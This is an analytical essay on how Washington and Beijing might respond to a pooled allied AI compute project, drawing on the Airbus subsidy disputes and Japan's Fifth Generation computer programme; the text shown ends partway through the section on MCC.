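# Likely US and Chinese reactions to an allied AI pole, judged from past autonomy projects

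## What an allied AI pole is and how a superpower can react to one

An allied AI pole is a group of US allies and partners that pools AI capacity under its own control, so that neither the United States nor China can switch it off. None exists yet. The EU, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom are among those discussing whether to pool money, chips and researchers to build one, and several groups of researchers have published plans. Such participants are usually called middle powers, which are states with real economic or technical weight that cannot match either superpower alone. It is uncertain how Washington and Beijing would react, but both have responded to autonomy projects before, in which allies build something they could have kept getting from the United States. Examples include projects in aircraft, computers and satellite navigation.

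The case for pooling starts with compute, the specialised chips on which developers train and run AI models. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. By its figures, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of compute) in October 2025, and the other six G7 countries together had 79,000, roughly a fourteenth as much. A country with so little compute can import foreign models and risk the supplier restricting them, or it can hold back and fall behind economically and militarily. The paper calls the first outcome dependency and the second weakness.

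An allied AI pole differs from a national champion or a US-led club in who controls it. A national champion, such as Mistral in France, is one country's favoured company. At most one government funds it, and its owners can sell it. Public AI's *Airbus for AI*, by the economist Diane Coyle and three co-authors, cites Silo, a Finnish AI company that had access to publicly funded supercomputers before the American chipmaker AMD bought it. A US-led club pools resources, as a pole does, but Washington sets the terms. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes such a club, in which allies under American leadership would jointly pay for the clusters used to train frontier models (the most capable of their day). Pax Silica, the AI supply chain grouping that Washington launched in December 2025, is an existing example.

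A regulatory bloc works through rules and the size of its market. It can fine a foreign supplier but has no replacement if that supplier leaves. *Programmable Sovereignty* offers a halfway position, in which states rely mainly on rules and hold just enough pooled compute to make their dependence reversible.

In practice, independence from a superpower is a matter of degree, and much of any American reaction would probably depend on how independent the pole is. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* describes allied capacity that would operate inside Pax Silica where interests converge and alongside it where they diverge. Any pole that starts soon will also run largely on American-designed chips. Washington could not easily switch off chips that the members already own and house, but it could refuse to license further shipments.

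### What exists and what is proposed

Abecassis and colleagues make the fullest case for a pole. Their economic argument is that countries could share the cost of training a model and each pay for its own use. The training cost is fixed however many people use the model, while the cost of use grows with the number of users. A companion article, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, compares training to writing a book and use to printing copies. The blueprint projects that the cost of a leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of a leading cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion.

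On the supply side, the blueprint lists JUPITER, a German supercomputer with 24,000 graphics processors, and five planned EU "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. For talent, it reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or currently work in a country other than the United States or China.

That last figure includes Canadian or French researchers who have spent twenty years in California, so it measures whom a pole might try to recruit but is weak evidence of whom it could get. The compute claim also needs qualifying, as Abecassis and colleagues partly do themselves. Existing and planned machines would probably be enough to produce a frontier model within a few years, but keeping up as the frontier advances would take significantly more investment.

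Any estimate of how much more is needed is guesswork. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates $500 billion over four years, including about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, and admits that the compute figures might be off by a lot. The five gigafactories would supply perhaps a sixth of those chips and must also serve other users. Abecassis and colleagues reply, in effect, that clever design can substitute for scale, and cite DeepSeek and Mistral, which came near the leading models for less money. Leicht thinks this misreads the published figures, because the price of a final training run leaves out the earlier experiments and the compute used by the lab's own coding agents. Leicht's argument seems stronger, at least for a project that aims to stay at the frontier. A pole designed to follow some months behind could cost far less and would presumably alarm Washington less.

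Companies and governments have so far built something much smaller. On 24 April 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere announced a partnership with Aleph Alpha, a German one. Goldman (2026), in *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers*, reported that Schwarz Group, the German retailer behind Lidl and a major shareholder in Aleph Alpha, had committed $600 million in future financing, little more than a thousandth of Leicht's estimate. By October, Cohere was "effectively acquiring" its partner, according to McLauchlan (2026) in *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*, and Ottawa was taking a financial stake in the company. The Canadian and German governments had already launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology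 Alliance* (2026). The result looks like a national champion shared by two countries. It could become part of a pole, though Leicht would take over such firms' staff and technology and discard their structures, since none of them has come close to the frontier.

The Canada-EU Alliance for the Future, which both sides launched in Montréal on 30 October 2026, involves governments more directly. In the European Council's *Canada and the European Union Building Together an Alliance for the Future* (2026), the leaders promise joint work on the technologies that support AI, including "trusted and sovereign cloud and compute infrastructure", data, models and software. The firm commitment is limited to Canada joining EuroHPC, the EU agency that combines European and national money to buy supercomputers. Canadian researchers and companies can now apply for time on its JUPITER supercomputer. McLauchlan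 counts 14 supercomputers, 10 quantum computers and 19 "AI factories" in the whole network. Canada is also planning a public AI supercomputer under an $890 million programme, and its AI minister, Evan Solomon, has indicated that the machine could join the network later.

*Europe and Canada Plot a Digital Alliance as US Ties Fray* (Scott, 2026) identifies only three technology items in the Montréal package that had got past the proposal stage: the negotiations on digital trade, a pact between competition authorities, and the EuroHPC membership. New AI infrastructure remains a proposal. The alliance therefore pools some computing time, but none of the three items creates a joint laboratory or would replace an American model if the allies lost access to it.

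The declared purpose goes well beyond hardware. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026) lists AI with semiconductors and payment systems among the things a sovereign country needs secure access to. EuroHPC JU's *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2026) describes the EU's mission as "strategic autonomy" in supercomputing and AI. A superpower may well respond to such declarations before there is much else to respond to.

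### Six reactions

A superpower that notices an autonomy project has six broad options. The table lists signs an outsider can look for. The examples are only meant to clarify each term.

| Reaction | What the superpower does | Observable sign | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstruct | Tries to stop, delay or weaken the project by threats, denial of inputs, tariffs or separate offers to members | A warning letter, a refused export licence, a tariff order, a side deal with one member | In December 2001 the US deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to European defence ministers to warn against Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system |
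| Accelerate | Speeds up its own programme because of the project, beyond what it would have done anyway | New money or earlier deadlines that depart from existing plans, with evidence that the project was the reason | In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency began its Strategic Computing Initiative and pointed to Japan's Fifth Generation computer project (whether this passes the test is disputable) |
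| Bandwagon | Joins the project, buys from it or adopts its standards | An accession agreement, a purchase contract, a change in technical rules | In 2003 China signed up to Galileo |
| Negotiate | Accepts that the project will exist and bargains over its terms | Formal talks that take the project's survival for granted | In 1992 Washington and the European Community agreed limits on state support for airliners, two decades after Airbus began |
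| Absorb | Draws the members into an alternative that it leads | Members take seats in the superpower's own grouping | Pax Silica offers allies a place in an American-led supply chain; WAICO, the AI cooperation organisation that China launched in July 2026, could serve Beijing in the same way |
| Ignore | Makes no change of policy because of the project | Budgets, licences and diplomatic messages stay as they were | Washington had no visible policy response to Quaero, a Franco-German search engine project of 2005 |

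Some of these reactions are easy to confuse. Leicht imagines Washington offering the United Kingdom large data centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls. If the offer requires London to stay out of the allied project, it is obstruction by separate offer. If it gives London a seat in an American scheme that does the same job as the allied one, it is absorption. The same package could do both, and one could tell only from its terms. Ignoring is hard to identify for a different reason, since an absence of policy can mean that officials never noticed the project, thought it would fail, or were waiting to see how it developed.

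The six terms here refer only to the conduct of governments. American companies might sell chips and cloud services to an allied pole that their government was trying to stop, so a sale is evidence of bandwagoning only if the government itself is the buyer or partner.

A dated sequence of actions describes a superpower's reaction better than a single label, because the reaction can change over time or combine several approaches at once. Washington issued a warning over Galileo in 2001, but by June 2004 it had signed an agreement with the EU on how Galileo and GPS would coexist. Leicht expects pressure on the coalition through trade and security cooperation, together with generous offers to individual members. Leicht considers the UK, Japan and South Korea the least likely to join reliably because they need American security guarantees. One ministry may threaten while another bargains. A threat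 may even be the start of a negotiation, and the test is whether the allies could meet the demand and still have their project.

### Balancing and bandwagoning

"Bandwagon" comes from international relations theory, where it has a different meaning. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), the political scientist Stephen Walt described two ways states respond to a dangerous power. They balance if they ally with others against it, and they bandwagon if they align with it, usually in the hope that it will leave them alone. Walt argued that balancing is much more common, and that the states that bandwagon are mainly weak ones without useful allies.

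Randall Schweller objected in "Bandwagoning for Profit" (1994) that this definition covers only a kind of surrender. States often join the stronger side when nothing threatens them, because they expect a share of the gains. Italy did so when it entered the war in June 1940, as France was collapsing.

In both accounts, the state that bandwagons is typically the weaker party. With an allied AI pole, it would be the stronger one, a superpower. The allies are doing something like mild balancing against their dependence on both a friend and a rival. Neither superpower has to fear attack from the pole, so Walt's motive for bandwagoning mostly disappears. Schweller's motive, the prospect of gain, still applies. Washington might want a say in the pole's standards, and Beijing might want technology or a market that the United States denies it.

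If the United States brought fourteen times the compute of the other G7 countries into a joint project, and votes were proportional to contributions, the allies would lose control of it. "Bandwagon" in the adapted sense therefore applies only while the original members keep control, and "absorb" is the correct word once control passes to the superpower. Buying the pole's models or adopting its standards would not give the superpower control.

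Acceleration fits the older vocabulary better. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz distinguished balancing through alliances from balancing through a state's own efforts. A superpower that builds faster because of a rival project is balancing through its own efforts. These theories mostly concern adversaries, but Washington would be reacting to countries it defends. It would have more ways to apply pressure on them, and doing so would put more at risk.

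### When faster spending counts as acceleration

A superpower has accelerated only if it spends more than it would have without the allied project. No one can observe what it would have spent otherwise, so a rise in spending after the allies' announcement proves very little by itself.

The difficulty is especially great in AI because baseline spending is rising so fast. Abecassis and colleagues cite an expected $300 billion or more of AI infrastructure spending by US companies in 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts 2026 spending by the biggest American technology companies at about $670 billion. The two counts may not match exactly, but spending roughly doubled in a year when no allied pole existed. Leicht's project, at $125 billion a year, would come to less than a fifth of the 2026 figure. With spending growing this fast, even a real response to the allies could be invisible in the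 totals.

A budget that officials revised after the project appeared would be better evidence if internal papers gave the project as the reason. So would new money for precisely the field the allies had entered. Speeches are weaker evidence, because an official who wants funds has a strong incentive to point to a foreign competitor whether or not it changed anyone's mind. The most serious competing explanation is the superpowers' rivalry with each other, which would raise spending in both countries with or without a third project. The same comparison applies when a government responds by loosening safety rules or speeding up permits instead of spending more.

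*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that a neutral coalition with its own advanced AI could instead calm a race between states, because falling behind would then have less drastic consequences. This is a conjecture, and it assumes that the superpowers would regard the coalition as neutral. Beijing might well see a group of American allies as an extension of American power, whatever the members intended.

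For each earlier autonomy project, we need to establish what Washington and Beijing did, in what order, and which features of the project or of the allies' dependence explain their choices. If either of them spent more on its own programme, we also need evidence that it would have spent less if the allies had built nothing.

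## Airbus: subsidy disputes and settlements, 1970 to 2026

Washington and its allies have argued over Airbus for longer than over any other autonomy project. French and German manufacturers founded Airbus in December 1970 to build a wide-body airliner, the A300, when American companies made most of the jets that Western airlines flew. A Spanish company joined in 1971 and British Aerospace in 1979. European airlines could still buy from Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed, and for several years most did. By 2003 Airbus was delivering more airliners than Boeing. In October 2026 American and European officials were still arguing about how Europe finances Airbus.

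### Launch aid and the American objection

European governments paid for much of the development through launch aid. A government lends the manufacturer part of the cost of developing a new aircraft, and the manufacturer repays the loan through a levy on each one it sells. If a government lends $1 billion against a levy of $2 million on each of the first 500 aircraft, and Airbus sells only 250, the government loses half its money. Airbus stopped building the A380 in 2021 after 251 deliveries, with part of the aircraft's launch loans still outstanding.

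Washington objected because the governments charged less for this money than a bank would have for such an uncertain project, and because they took on some of Airbus's risk. A company that shares its losses with taxpayers can launch aircraft that a private rival would consider too risky. Boeing had staked its survival on the 747 in the late 1960s and nearly failed. Airbus could keep launching new models until it had a full range.

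The Europeans replied that Boeing was subsidised too, through military and space contracts. Macmillan's *High-Technology Export Subsidies*, a textbook chapter, draws the same contrast between direct support for Airbus's launch costs and defence research that Boeing could reuse in airliners. Washington had also intervened in the civil aircraft market in 1971, when Congress agreed to guarantee $250 million of bank loans to Lockheed, whose TriStar competed with the A300.

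### The agreements of 1979 and 1992

Airbus sold few aircraft before 1978, when Eastern Air Lines became its first large American customer by ordering 23 A300s. American officials and manufacturers complained about the cheap export credit behind the sale. In 1979 the United States and the Europeans signed the Agreement on Trade in Civil Aircraft under the GATT, the trade treaty that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO). The agreement abolished tariffs on civil aircraft, engines and most parts, but its subsidy rules were vague. Governments would "seek to avoid" harming trade, and prices should be based on a reasonable expectation of recovering costs. European governments could argue that launch aid met this standard because they expected to be repaid.

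The dispute sharpened after Airbus launched the A320 in 1984, because it competed with the Boeing 737 and the McDonnell Douglas MD-80 in the best-selling part of the market. The Reagan administration considered a case under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets Washington investigate foreign practices and impose tariffs in response, and which it has since used against European digital rules. The administration chose to negotiate instead. The United States later filed a narrower GATT complaint about a German scheme that protected Airbus's German partner against a falling dollar, and a panel ruled for the United States in early 1992.

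In July of that year the two sides signed an agreement that banned new production subsidies and limited launch aid to 33% of an aircraft's development cost. Manufacturers had to repay this aid with interest within 17 years. The agreement also capped indirect support, chiefly the civil benefits of defence and space research, at 3% of the annual civil turnover of a country's aircraft industry and 4% of any single company's.

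Washington conceded that launch aid was legitimate within a limit and that its own research contracts could count as support. The Europeans accepted a ceiling of a third, which their earlier programmes had exceeded. But by then Airbus had a range of aircraft and a growing customer base, so the ceiling was much easier to work within than it would have been in 1970.

### Two cases at the WTO

The 1992 agreement lasted until 2004. During that year's election campaign, George W. Bush promised Boeing workers an end to EU subsidies for Airbus. Oatley (2019), in *A State-Centered Approach to Trade Politics*, treats this promise as an acknowledgement of Boeing's political influence. On 6 October the United States withdrew from the agreement and filed a complaint at the WTO. Airbus was then preparing the A350 to compete with Boeing's new 787 and could have asked for launch aid again. The EU suspected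 that the United States had another motive for withdrawing, which was that support for the 787 would have breached the 1992 limits, and it brought its own case.

| | DS316, against the EU | DS353, against the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Main support at issue | Launch aid for Airbus models from the A300 to the A380 | NASA and Pentagon research money, federal tax breaks for exporters, state and local tax breaks |
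| First appeal ruling | 2011: launch aid had cost Boeing sales | 2012: research money had helped Boeing develop the 787 and, along with tax breaks, had cost Airbus sales |
| Ruling on compliance | May 2018: loans for the A380 and A350 still caused harm | March 2019: a Washington State tax cut still caused harm |
| Retaliation award | $7.5 billion of trade a year, October 2019 | $4 billion of trade a year, October 2020 |
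| Extra duties importers paid, 2019–2020 | $2.2 billion | $1.1 billion |

WTO law separates prohibited subsidies, which a government must withdraw, from actionable ones, which break the rules only if they harm another member. In 2010 the first panel ruled that three governments' launch aid loans for the A380 were prohibited, but the appeal judges reversed that finding in 2011. Washington had proved injury, but Europe could keep giving Airbus launch aid on terms that did not harm other members.

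The retaliatory tariffs fell mostly on people outside the aircraft industry. The European Commission's factsheet *EU-US Disputes on Large Civil Aircraft* lists the rates on both sides as 15% on aircraft and 25% on other goods. The United States targeted wine, spirits and cheese. The EU's targets included tractors, sweet potatoes, ketchup and Pacific salmon, according to The Sun's *WTO members give green light for EU sanctions against US*. Such lists are meant to anger the other side's constituents, and both governments wanted a settlement soon afterwards. In its retaliation order of November 2020, the European Commission already said it would suspend its duties if Washington did the same.

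The practical concessions made by then were modest. Washington State had repealed its tax cut in the spring of 2020, and in July France and Spain had agreed with Airbus to raise the cost of their A350 loans. After sixteen years of litigation, Airbus paid more for launch aid but still received public money.

### The truce of 2021 and its survival in 2026

In March 2021 the United States and the European Union suspended their tariffs for four months, and in June they extended the suspension to five years. Each agreed to finance its manufacturer on market terms and to fund research openly. They also promised to work together against the "non-market practices" of third parties, which meant China. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Call by United States Trade Representative Ambassador Katherine Tai* (2021), Tai spoke of "coming together against a common threat" and warned that the tariffs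 could return if European support crossed a red line. FlightGlobal reported that the two sides also agreed to examine cross-border aerospace investments more closely, to keep state-financed competitors from acquiring Western technology.

The deal left the old subsidies unresolved. William Reinsch, a former US trade official, said in HeraldNet's *EU, US reach deal to end Airbus-Boeing trade dispute* that the two sides had "kicked the can down the road" on whether Airbus must repay them.

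Five years later, Euronews (2026) reported on 11 June that neither side had announced an extension, with a month to go. The Trump administration had planned to decide in July whether to act under Section 301. The EU extended its own suspension from 11 July. According to *EU-US Boeing Airbus dispute*, by the grain trade association Gafta, it did so because the United States had not reimposed its tariffs and nothing of substance had changed. Britain announced in its *Notice on the cooperative framework for Large Civil Aircraft* (2026) that its separate arrangement with the United States would also continue.

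Washington announced nothing, and legally it did not have to. Under the Federal Register's *Suspension of Action* (2021), the US Trade Representative had formally terminated the tariffs and reserved the right to reinstate them after a review, so they stayed off unless the US decided otherwise. Air Freight News' *Boeing asks US to intervene over record EU loan to Airbus*, a Reuters story, describes the truce as "extended indefinitely" and cites four people who considered the WTO dispute effectively buried for now. That fairly describes the practical result, but the truce now depends on each government separately choosing not to act, and either can change its mind because there is no renewed agreement to break.

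Within days, on 9 July, President Trump signed a proclamation (Federal Register, 2026) accepting a finding that imports of aircraft, engines and parts threaten US national security. He ordered talks with trading partners instead of immediate tariffs, with a progress report due by 5 January 2027. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributed the industry's lost market share to "decades of foreign government market interventions". The administration presumably had Airbus mainly in mind.

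The other source of trouble was a loan from the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's lending arm. On 29 June the bank had announced €3 billion for Airbus research, its largest corporate loan ever, beginning with €1 billion. In Euronews' *Airbus loan shows Europe reclaiming strategic autonomy, EIB chief says* (2026), the bank's president presented it as a step towards strategic autonomy. Boeing asked the US government to demand to see its terms, and noted that the loan runs to 2030, when Airbus hopes to start developing a successor to the A320neo. The EIB replied that it was a normal loan carrying interest, and European sources added that the WTO had cleared similar loans.

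By 26 October the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, had still received no details and warned that the loan risked violating the 2021 deal. *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the wider US-EU trade agreement, with its 15% tariff ceiling, could also be in danger. The EU said it remained "fully committed" to the 2021 terms, according to Naharnet's *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell who is right while the interest rate stays private. The EU could satisfy Greer's demand by disclosing or repricing the loan, without giving up Airbus.

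### Krugman's entry game

Economists have long used this rivalry to show how a subsidy might pay for itself. In *Is Free Trade Passé?*, Krugman (1987) imagines that Boeing and Airbus can each build a 150-seat airliner, purely for export, in a market with room for only one profitable producer. Boeing has a head start and can commit to production before Airbus decides. The figures below are profits beyond a normal return on capital, with Boeing's first in each pair. The last column extends Krugman's example to a case where Washington retaliates by paying Boeing the same subsidy.

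| Who builds | No subsidy | Europe pays Airbus 10 | Both governments pay 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −5, −5 | −5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Only Boeing | 100, 0 | 100, 0 | 110, 0 |
| Only Airbus | 0, 100 | 0, 110 | 0, 110 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Outcome** | Only Boeing builds | Only Airbus builds | Both build |
| **Net result after paying the subsidy** | US 100, Europe 0 | US 0, Europe 100 | US −5, Europe −5 |

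Without a subsidy, Boeing commits first, and Airbus stays out because it would lose 5 by following. If Europe promises Airbus the subsidy of 10 in advance, Airbus earns 5 even when competing with Boeing, so it will build regardless of what Boeing does. Boeing foresees this and withdraws, because it would lose 5 by competing. Airbus then makes 110. After subtracting the 10 that taxpayers paid, Europe has gained 100 that would otherwise have gone to the United States.

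If both governments pay, each company earns at least 5 by building, so both enter. But each side has spent 10 to obtain a profit of 5, so Europe would have done better not to start. The United States would also do better not to retaliate, since it loses 5 by matching the subsidy and nothing if Boeing does not build. A threat to match is therefore believable only if Washington values an aircraft industry at more than 5 for other reasons, such as defence or jobs, as it evidently does.

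If a subsidy wins Europe 100, retaliatory tariffs must cost Europe more than 100 to deter the subsidy. But that gain depends on Boeing leaving the market. Macmillan gives a variant in which Boeing has lower costs and makes a profit of 5 even with Airbus in the market. A subsidy of 25 then brings Airbus in with a profit of 20, but Boeing stays, so Europe is 5 worse off even without tariffs.

Boeing stayed in the market, but the weaker American companies left. Lockheed stopped making airliners in the 1980s, and Boeing took over McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Demand for air travel grew until it could support two large producers, which the game assumes cannot happen. The game's last column, in which both sides provide public money and both companies build, is closest to what happened. But the game also leaves out home customers. American airlines gained a second supplier to bargain with, so the competition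 that hurt Boeing partly benefited the United States.

The other large difference between the game and the history is timing. In the game, any move to keep Airbus out must come before it commits to build. The United States imposed its tariffs in 2019, almost half a century after Airbus began, when they could affect the terms of its financing but hardly threaten its existence. To prevent Airbus, the United States would have had to act in the early 1970s, when the company had few orders and officials in Washington had little reason to take it seriously.

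### Did Washington spend more because of Airbus?

The first DS353 panel found that Boeing received at least $5.3 billion in US subsidies between 1989 and 2006, about half of it from NASA. This finding does not establish whether Airbus caused any of the spending.

Most US support for Boeing is better explained by causes other than competition with Airbus. The Pentagon's contribution to airliners predates Airbus, since Boeing developed the 707 and the Air Force's KC-135 tanker from the same prototype in the 1950s. The federal tax breaks were open to exporters in general. Washington State offered its tax cut in 2003, worth about $3.2 billion over twenty years, because Boeing had invited American states to bid for the 787 assembly line. It extended the package in 2013, again to keep Boeing from building a new model elsewhere. Both times, Washington was competing with other states. Airbus mattered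 at most indirectly, by giving Boeing a reason to cut costs.

NASA's aeronautics research in the 1990s is the best candidate for a case of acceleration. In February 1993 Bill Clinton told Boeing workers that most of their layoffs would not have happened without $26 billion of European money for Airbus. In those years NASA expanded its Advanced Subsonic Technology programme, which openly aimed to help American manufacturers defend their market share. This comes close to meeting the test for acceleration, which is new money for the field the allies had entered, with the allies as the stated reason. But the programme was small, and NASA closed it at the end of the decade. NASA's aeronautics budget then shrank during the years in which Airbus overtook Boeing, which suggests that the government was not racing against Airbus.

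Washington seems to have reacted more strongly to the prestige and technological ambition of Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, than to Airbus's subsidised wide-body, the A300. Within days of Pan Am taking options on Concorde in June 1963, President Kennedy announced an American supersonic airliner, with the government to pay most of the development cost. Concorde clearly affected the timing of that announcement. Congress cancelled the American aircraft in March 1971, three months after Airbus was founded, and did not finance a replacement to compete with the A300.

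### American parts in European aircraft

The A300 flew on General Electric engines, and when Eastern bought it in 1978, General Electric helped to finance the sale, against Boeing's interests. American companies also make engines for later models. Buyers of the A320neo choose between an engine from Pratt & Whitney and one from CFM, a joint venture of General Electric and the French company Safran. Airbus puts the American share of its aircraft procurement at about 40%. The two-firm game leaves out that every Airbus sale therefore earns money for American suppliers, which have their own factories and support in the Senate.

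Airbus increased this stake when it opened an A320 assembly line in Mobile, Alabama, in 2015. Washington's first tariff list in 2019 covered finished aircraft but left out the large sections that Mobile needed. The Trump administration added some of those sections just before leaving office. When Washington threatened new aircraft tariffs in 2025, Delta Air Lines and the head of Airbus's American arm were among those who objected, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Five Nations and EU Urge Trump Not to Impose New Airplane Tariffs*. The same article reports that the EU buys about $12 billion of American aircraft and sells the US about $8 billion. The administration exempted aircraft and parts later that year.

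In February 2008 the US Air Force chose a tanker based on the Airbus A330, which Northrop Grumman and Airbus's parent company had offered together. Boeing protested, government auditors found faults in the procedure, and Boeing won the second competition in 2011. American diplomacy has also usually favoured Boeing. An essay in The New York Review of Books mentions that Clinton persuaded Saudi Arabia to order Boeing aircraft instead of Airbus ones.

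Washington also has leverage over Airbus because its aircraft contain American parts. In 1972 the Nixon administration refused to let General Electric share the core of a bomber engine with its French partner. It relented in 1973, after Nixon met President Pompidou, on condition that General Electric build the core in the United States. The resulting engine later powered much of the A320 fleet. In 2018 Washington revoked the licences that Airbus needed to sell jets with American parts to Iran, and an order for about 100 aircraft collapsed after three deliveries. Airbus freed Europe from having to buy American airliners, but Washington can still block Airbus sales to some countries.

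So American suppliers probably restrained Washington in two ways. They lobbied against measures that would hurt them, and Airbus's dependence on them meant that Washington lost less control than the language of Airbus's founders suggested. The evidence for the lobbying is better than for the effect of dependence, since officials rarely explain in public why they did not act.

### Beijing as customer, partner and competitor

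China bought its first Airbus aircraft in 1985 and soon found it useful to have two suppliers. In April 1996, when relations with Washington were strained over Taiwan and human rights, Premier Li Peng signed a deal in Paris for Airbus aircraft worth about $1.5 billion and openly connected such orders with political cooperation. In March 2019, during the first Trump administration's trade war, China ordered 300 Airbus aircraft during President Xi Jinping's visit to France. In April 2025 Beijing told its airlines to stop taking Boeing deliveries, and it lifted the ban in May after a tariff truce.

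Europe came under the same pressure in 2012, when China held up Airbus orders because the EU had begun to charge foreign airlines for their carbon emissions. Airbus lobbied against the charge, and the EU suspended it for long-haul flights that November.

Beijing also wanted a share in production. Airbus and Chinese manufacturers planned a joint 100-seat aircraft in 1996, but the talks collapsed two years later. A smaller project, an A320 assembly line, succeeded. China ordered 150 A320s in December 2005 while negotiating for the line, and Airbus opened it in Tianjin in September 2008, its first outside Europe. Chinese partners hold 49% of the venture. At first the workers assembled large sections shipped from Europe, so China gained more experience in assembly and quality control than in design. Airbus opened second A320 lines in both Mobile and Tianjin in October 2025, so it has production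 at risk in both the US and China.

China founded its own airliner manufacturer, COMAC, in May 2008, four months before the Tianjin opening. COMAC's C919, a competitor to the A320 and the 737, entered service in May 2023. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2020 that COMAC had received between $49 billion and $72 billion in state-related support, far more than the sums in either WTO case. COMAC is hard to read as a reaction to Airbus, because its purpose is to end dependence on both Western suppliers, and Chinese engineers had already flown an airliner, the Y-10, in 1980, before China owned any Airbus aircraft. The C919 still depends on an engine from CFM. Washington suspended export licences for that engine in May 2025, during a dispute over rare earths, and restored them in July.

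### The sequence of reactions

Washington largely ignored Airbus until 1978, apart from the engine licence, then negotiated the 1979 agreement. From the mid-1980s it combined threats with bargaining until the 1992 settlement. From 2004 to 2020 it tried to obstruct Airbus through litigation and tariffs, and in 2021 it returned to negotiation. Since July 2026 it has been negotiating under the threat of new tariffs. It accelerated at most slightly in the 1990s, and nearly bandwagoned with the 2008 tanker purchase. It never offered the Europeans an American-led programme that would have absorbed theirs.

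Even the US obstruction of Airbus was mostly a fight over terms. The end to subsidies that Bush demanded might have killed the company in 1975, but by 2004 it could probably have survived without launch aid, though it would have introduced fewer new models or introduced them later.

Beijing cooperated with Airbus from 1985, first by buying its aircraft and later by helping to produce them, and used its orders as leverage throughout. From 2008 it also built up a competitor, for its own reasons. It had little motive to obstruct Airbus, which gave it an alternative supplier whenever it quarrelled with Washington.

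## Japan's computer and chip programmes and the American response, 1981 to 1991

Japan's Fifth Generation computer project provoked an American response while it was still a plan, whereas Airbus had been selling aircraft for several years before Washington took much notice. The Japanese project is also the only earlier autonomy project that was about AI. In the same decade, Japanese companies took most of the world market for memory chips from American ones, and Japan tried to design its own fighter. Washington responded far more gently to the computer project than to either of these.

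### A computer built for reasoning

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) presented its Fifth Generation computer project to foreign researchers in Tokyo in October 1981. Until then Japanese manufacturers had mostly followed American designs, and several built machines to run IBM's software. The risks of that dependence showed in June 1982, when the FBI arrested employees of Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric for trying to buy IBM's secrets. MITI wanted computers of Japanese design that could store knowledge, reason about it and handle ordinary language. It also wanted to answer the charge that Japan lived off other countries' research, so it promised to share the results with researchers abroad.

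The engineers chose logic programming, in which a program is a list of facts and rules and the computer answers a question by proving the answer from them. Given the facts that Aiko lives in Kyoto and that Kyoto is in Japan, and the rule that anyone who lives in a city lives in that city's country, the computer can prove that Aiko lives in Japan. Each step in a proof is one logical inference. A typical workstation of the time managed about 100,000 inferences a second. MITI aimed for 100 million to 1 billion, which would require many processors working on different parts of a proof at once. Ueda (2018), in *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency*, describes combining logical reasoning with parallel hardware as the project's technical goal.

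MITI planned the Fifth Generation Computer Project as three years of preliminary research from 1982, four years of building subsystems, and three more to complete a prototype. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. IBM spent more than three times that amount on research and development in 1982 alone.

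### The alarm in Washington

The best-known warning was *The Fifth Generation* (1983), in which the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued that Japan was about to take over AI, as it had other American inventions. In *Creative Computing* (1984), a magazine for computer hobbyists, they described knowledge as a "miracle product" that Japan meant to package and sell as other nations sell energy or food.

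Feigenbaum also told a House committee that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was one of the institutions that could answer Japan. Roland and Shiman (2002) note in *Strategic Computing* that DARPA had long funded his work and that other computer scientists derided him as "chicken little". Congress was more receptive. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, complained to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, that the administration seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. Cooper was asking for $50 million to start a new computing programme, and Battista advised him to spend substantially more.

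### The Strategic Computing Initiative, MCC and antitrust law

*Strategic Computing*, DARPA's plan of 28 October 1983 for its Strategic Computing Initiative, budgeted $50 million for fiscal year 1984, $95 million for 1985 and $150 million for 1986, as part of about $600 million over the first five years. DARPA would pay for better chips, parallel computers and AI software, and combine them in three military systems: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. President Reagan signed the appropriation on 8 December 1983. By 1993 DARPA had spent just over $1 billion on the initiative, in addition to its existing computer research.

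American industry organised its own response. Early in 1982 William Norris, chairman of Control Data, brought eighteen industry leaders together in Orlando, and they went on to form the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). It opened in Austin, Texas, in 1983 with nineteen member companies. Each paid $150,000 to join, a fee that later rose to $1 million, and then financed whichever research programmes interested it. The companies that financed a programme had exclusive use of its patents for three years. MCC spent about $300 million in its first eight years. IBM and AT&T stayed out, perhaps because both had only recently emerged from long antitrust cases.

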